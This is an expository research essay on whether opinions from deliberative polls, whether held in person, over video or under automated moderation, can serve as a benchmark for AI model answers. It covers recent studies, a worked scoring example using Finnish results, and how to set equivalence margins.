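Automated moderation makes large forums affordable, but it may change who takes part. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch ran a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, using quotas for age, gender, region and education to make the sample resemble the adult population (*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, 2025). Each person read descriptions of six tasks in running a deliberation, such as summarizing what people had said or detecting disruption. The researchers described three of the tasks, chosen at random, as done by AI and the other three as done by humans. After each description, they asked how interested the person would be in taking part.

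People were less willing to take part when AI performed the task, by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations), and expected the deliberation to be worse, by about 0.22 standard deviations. They were particularly hesitant about AI processing information and arguments, but rated it about the same as humans for checking facts.

The drop in willingness varied widely between people. The published estimates imply a drop of about 0.47 points for someone whose concern about AI risks is one standard deviation above average, but only 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation below. Willingness also fell less among people who saw more benefits in AI, or who thought it could develop human qualities such as a sense of humour.

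People who distrust AI may be underrepresented in a reflective reference, even if the sample matches the population in age and education. Suppose half the population is wary of AI and half is not. If 30 per cent of the wary people accept an invitation and 40 per cent of the others do, the wary make up 43 per cent of participants. If they differ from the others by two points on a 10-point question, the average is off by about 0.14 points. That error is small for one question, but it would shift the averages for every question about trust in AI in the same direction, so a standard for how AI should behave would give too little weight to the people most worried about AI.

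The experiment measured stated interest rather than attendance, and none of the respondents had just experienced the moderation they were judging. Experience might reassure them, since 83 per cent of Finnish participants under automated moderation were satisfied. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that most people who receive an invitation won't have that experience either. The Finnish trial can't show whether the type of moderator affects who attends, because people volunteered before the lottery assigned them to a format. Organizers could test this by randomly varying whether an invitation mentions a human or an automated moderator, and comparing who turns up.

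### Models scored against deliberated opinions

Research from 2025 and 2026 has begun to compare models with people who have deliberated, though most of it does not grade models' answers against those people's opinions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) scores a model's influence on its users. The researchers took 65 proposals from four American Deliberative Polls and asked 4,088 people in the United States for their views before and after a text conversation with one of six models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest, the control group, discussed travel. The researchers then tested whether opinions moved most on the same proposals, and in the same direction, as they had in the polls.

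The two patterns of change had a statistically significant association for both political questions (p = 0.02) and questions about AI chatbots (p = 0.01), with no evidence of an association in the control group. This doesn't show that the patterns match closely. Disagreement between Democrats and Republicans shrank in the original polls but not after the conversations with models. The six models had very similar effects, so the benchmark may be more useful for detecting changes in future models than for choosing between current ones.

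Only nine of the proposals came from an in-person poll, America in One Room in 2019. The others came from online polls, so the benchmark already relies mostly on a cheaper format. Hewitt and colleagues left out topics such as immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and they expect some of the remaining questions to need new polls soon. They also advise against training models to do well on the benchmark. A model could move opinions in the same direction as a poll by different means, and moving them the other way might sometimes be right.

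Another approach looks at how well people's reasons fit their conclusions. The Deliberative Reason Index uses a survey in which people rate statements about a topic and rank several policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are, both as correlations. The index is then

1 − 2 × the average gap between the two correlations.

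If two people's ratings correlate at 0.8 and their rankings at 0.7, the gap is 0.1 and the pair contributes 0.8. If their rankings correlate at only 0.3, the gap is 0.5 and the pair contributes 0. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports a study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri that gave such surveys to 54 models and compared the results with those of 526 people who had deliberated. The models averaged 0.18 and the people 0.34. People did better in 19 of 24 cases, although 31 of the models performed about as well as people on average.

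The index measures whether people who share reasons also share preferences, so two groups can reach opposite conclusions and both score highly. Because a model does not score higher for agreeing with the public, the index could supplement a reflective reference but not replace it.

No published work from these two years appears to train a model to match the opinions people hold after deliberating. The closest is DeliberationJudge, a small model described in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*. Its developers trained it on 4,500 people's ratings of summaries of public opinion, so it predicts whether someone will find a summary fair, not what they would think after discussing the question.

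Current models are poor at simulating participants, although doing so would be cheaper than any of the formats compared so far. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a 2017 Deliberative Poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, they created 498 simulated participants from survey records of real people's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Among real participants who took a side, 57.0 per cent favoured finishing the reactors at the start, 59.3 per cent after studying the materials and 59.2 per cent after three days of deliberation. Initial support in the simulated groups ranged from 29 to 89 per cent, and all six groups ended with a majority against finishing the reactors.

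The results were similar when the simulated participants could not see each other's arguments, so most of their change in opinion had little to do with discussion. Jang and colleagues gave them only short summaries and three rounds of debate, without experts or a moderator. A richer simulation might do better, but these results give researchers no reason to replace human participants with simulated ones.

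### A worked example with the Finnish results

Suppose a researcher uses the Finnish averages as an answer key. The model under test has learned what people think before they deliberate, and gives the average starting opinion of all participants on each statement, which Jäske reports as 5.5, 4.1, 7.3 and 6.1. The researcher scores it by its mean error, the average distance between its answers and the reference. Against the opinions of the in-person groups after deliberation, this is

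(|5.5 − 6.7| + |4.1 − 5.6| + |7.3 − 5.2| + |6.1 − 4.2|) / 4 ≈ 1.7 points.

The table compares this model with two others. One gives exactly the answers that the in-person groups reached, and the other answers 5 to everything. Lower scores are better.

| Model's answers | In-person reference | Human-moderated video reference | Automated video reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions before deliberation | 1.68 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
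| In-person opinions after deliberation | 0 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Always 5 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.05 |

The automated reference, which is the cheapest, ranks the model that repeats unreflective opinions above the one that reproduces the considered judgments of the in-person groups. If the in-person groups are the proper standard, a developer who used the automated reference to choose between the two models would pick the wrong one.

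Another weakness of this kind of scoring is that a model can do well without ever taking a position. The third model does so against both references with human moderators, because many of the averages lie near the middle of the scale. A serious benchmark would need more than four statements, including some on which considered opinion is clearly on one side.

Average opinion on the diesel tax ended on different sides of the midpoint in different formats, which is a problem for any benchmark that turns averages into right and wrong answers. A model that supports abolishing the tax would be wrong by the in-person reference and right by the automated one, and it could not be scored against the human-moderated video reference.

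The references differ partly because the groups started with different opinions. If we compare each format's final opinions with its own starting opinions, the errors of the unreflective model become 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the gap between the in-person and automated references shrinks by about a quarter. The surprising ranking under automated moderation also disappears if we add each format's shift to the same starting averages. The unreflective model and the in-person model then nearly tie, with errors of 0.78 and 0.75 against the automated reference. Failing to distinguish them would still be a serious fault in the cheaper automated reference.

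Sampling error also affects the scores. If answers have a standard deviation of 3 points, and members of small groups influence one another as much as the earlier calculations assumed, the average of 200 people has a standard error of about 0.26. Even a model that predicted the population's considered opinion exactly would have an expected error of about 0.2 points. On the diesel tax, the 95 per cent intervals run from 3.7 to 4.7 for the in-person groups and from 5.0 to 6.0 for the automated ones, so the two averages probably fall, though only narrowly, on different sides of the midpoint.

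The format matters much less when scoring changes in opinion, as Hewitt and colleagues do, instead of final opinions. Across the four statements, the shifts in the automated groups have a correlation of 0.98 with those in person. A high correlation was almost guaranteed, because opinions rose on both drug statements and fell on both fuel statements. Still, the result suggests that a cheap format could show which way deliberation moves people, even if it can't show how far. That may be enough to judge a model's influence on users, but not to judge the answers it gives.

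All four statements also concern public policy. People ask models moral questions too, such as whether to tell a dying relative the truth. These questions may involve fewer facts and depend more on what a person values. Deliberation might change such judgments less because there is less to learn, or more because people hear from others who have faced the same choice. The format might matter more or less for the same reasons. The proposals about chatbots in the Meta forums are closer to the questions a model faces, but nobody has compared how different formats affect judgments about them.

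### Whether the in-person result should be the standard

One view is that the other groups fall short of the standard set by the in-person groups. The in-person groups had the fullest deliberation, with long conversations and a moderator who could respond to participants, and they rated the experience more highly than the automated groups did. If opinions hardly moved on a technical question, the format may have given people too little help in working through it. On this view, the automated groups' result of 7.1 on fuel prices is a first impression that persisted because the discussion did not test it thoroughly.

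The other view is that larger shifts may come from social pressure, and that there is no special reason to treat any one format's results as right. The Geneva experiment shows that opinions can move a lot in poor discussions, and greater knowledge does not explain the larger shifts in the Finnish hotel. If participants found it easier to keep their own view at home, the smaller online shifts could reflect more independent judgment.

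The Finnish results count against the simplest version of this second view. If people conformed to what most of their group thought at the start, opinions should have stayed on the side where they began. But the in-person groups moved almost to the midpoint on fuel prices and crossed it on cannabis and the diesel tax. The lowest ratings for daring to say what they really thought also came from participants under automated moderation, not from those in the hotel. Confident speakers, or a sense of which opinion was more respectable, could still have put pressure on people, who don't always notice it. The case for the in-person standard is therefore somewhat stronger, but the evidence is indirect.

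A researcher who doesn't want to choose one format as the standard can treat the differences between formats as uncertainty. On the diesel tax, any answer from the in-person average of 4.2 to the automated average of 5.5 would count as consistent with deliberated opinion. The model that repeats opinions from before deliberation falls outside the range for each of the four statements, by an average of 0.5 points, so even this lenient standard is enough to identify its answers as unreflective. Researchers can't use it to tell which of two models inside the range is better.

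### Setting a margin from repeated in-person events

Even if the in-person result is the standard, we can't reasonably expect a video deliberation to match one in-person event more closely than a second in-person event would. The difference between the results of repeated in-person events is therefore a natural basis for the equivalence margin. Organizers could measure it by holding the same event several times, each with a new random sample of the same population. None of the in-person polls discussed here has been repeated in this way.

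Suppose five such events, with 200 people each, end with average opinions on the diesel tax of 4.0, 4.6, 4.2, 4.9 and 4.3. Their variance is 0.125, so the typical difference between two events is

√(2 × 0.125) = 0.50 points.

It would be tempting to use this as the margin, but part of it is only sampling error. Smaller events would disagree more and produce a wider margin, so a careless in-person standard would be easier for a cheap format to match. With the assumptions used above, sampling error accounts for a variance of about 0.065. Removing it leaves 0.060, and the typical difference becomes

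√(2 × 0.060) ≈ 0.35 points.

This reflects differences that would remain even with very large samples, such as differences caused by using different experts or by what was in the news. A more lenient margin would be about 0.7 points, the difference that 95 per cent of pairs of events would stay within. Either margin should be well below the effect of deliberation itself, because otherwise a format that changed nobody's mind could pass.

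Five events give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation between events. The true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. A cheaper starting point would be to repeatedly divide the small groups at a single event into two random halves and compare their averages. This would underestimate the disagreement between events, because both halves would hear the same experts on the same day. A margin that suits one topic also may not suit another. In Finland, the in-person and automated formats were close on drugs and far apart on fuel, so the repeated events should cover at least one familiar question and one technical one.

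A narrow margin also requires a large trial. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the formats have the same effect, researchers would need about 320 people in each format for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence within 0.7 points. For a margin of 0.35 points, they would need about 1,270 in each format, more than six times the number who met in the Finnish hotel.
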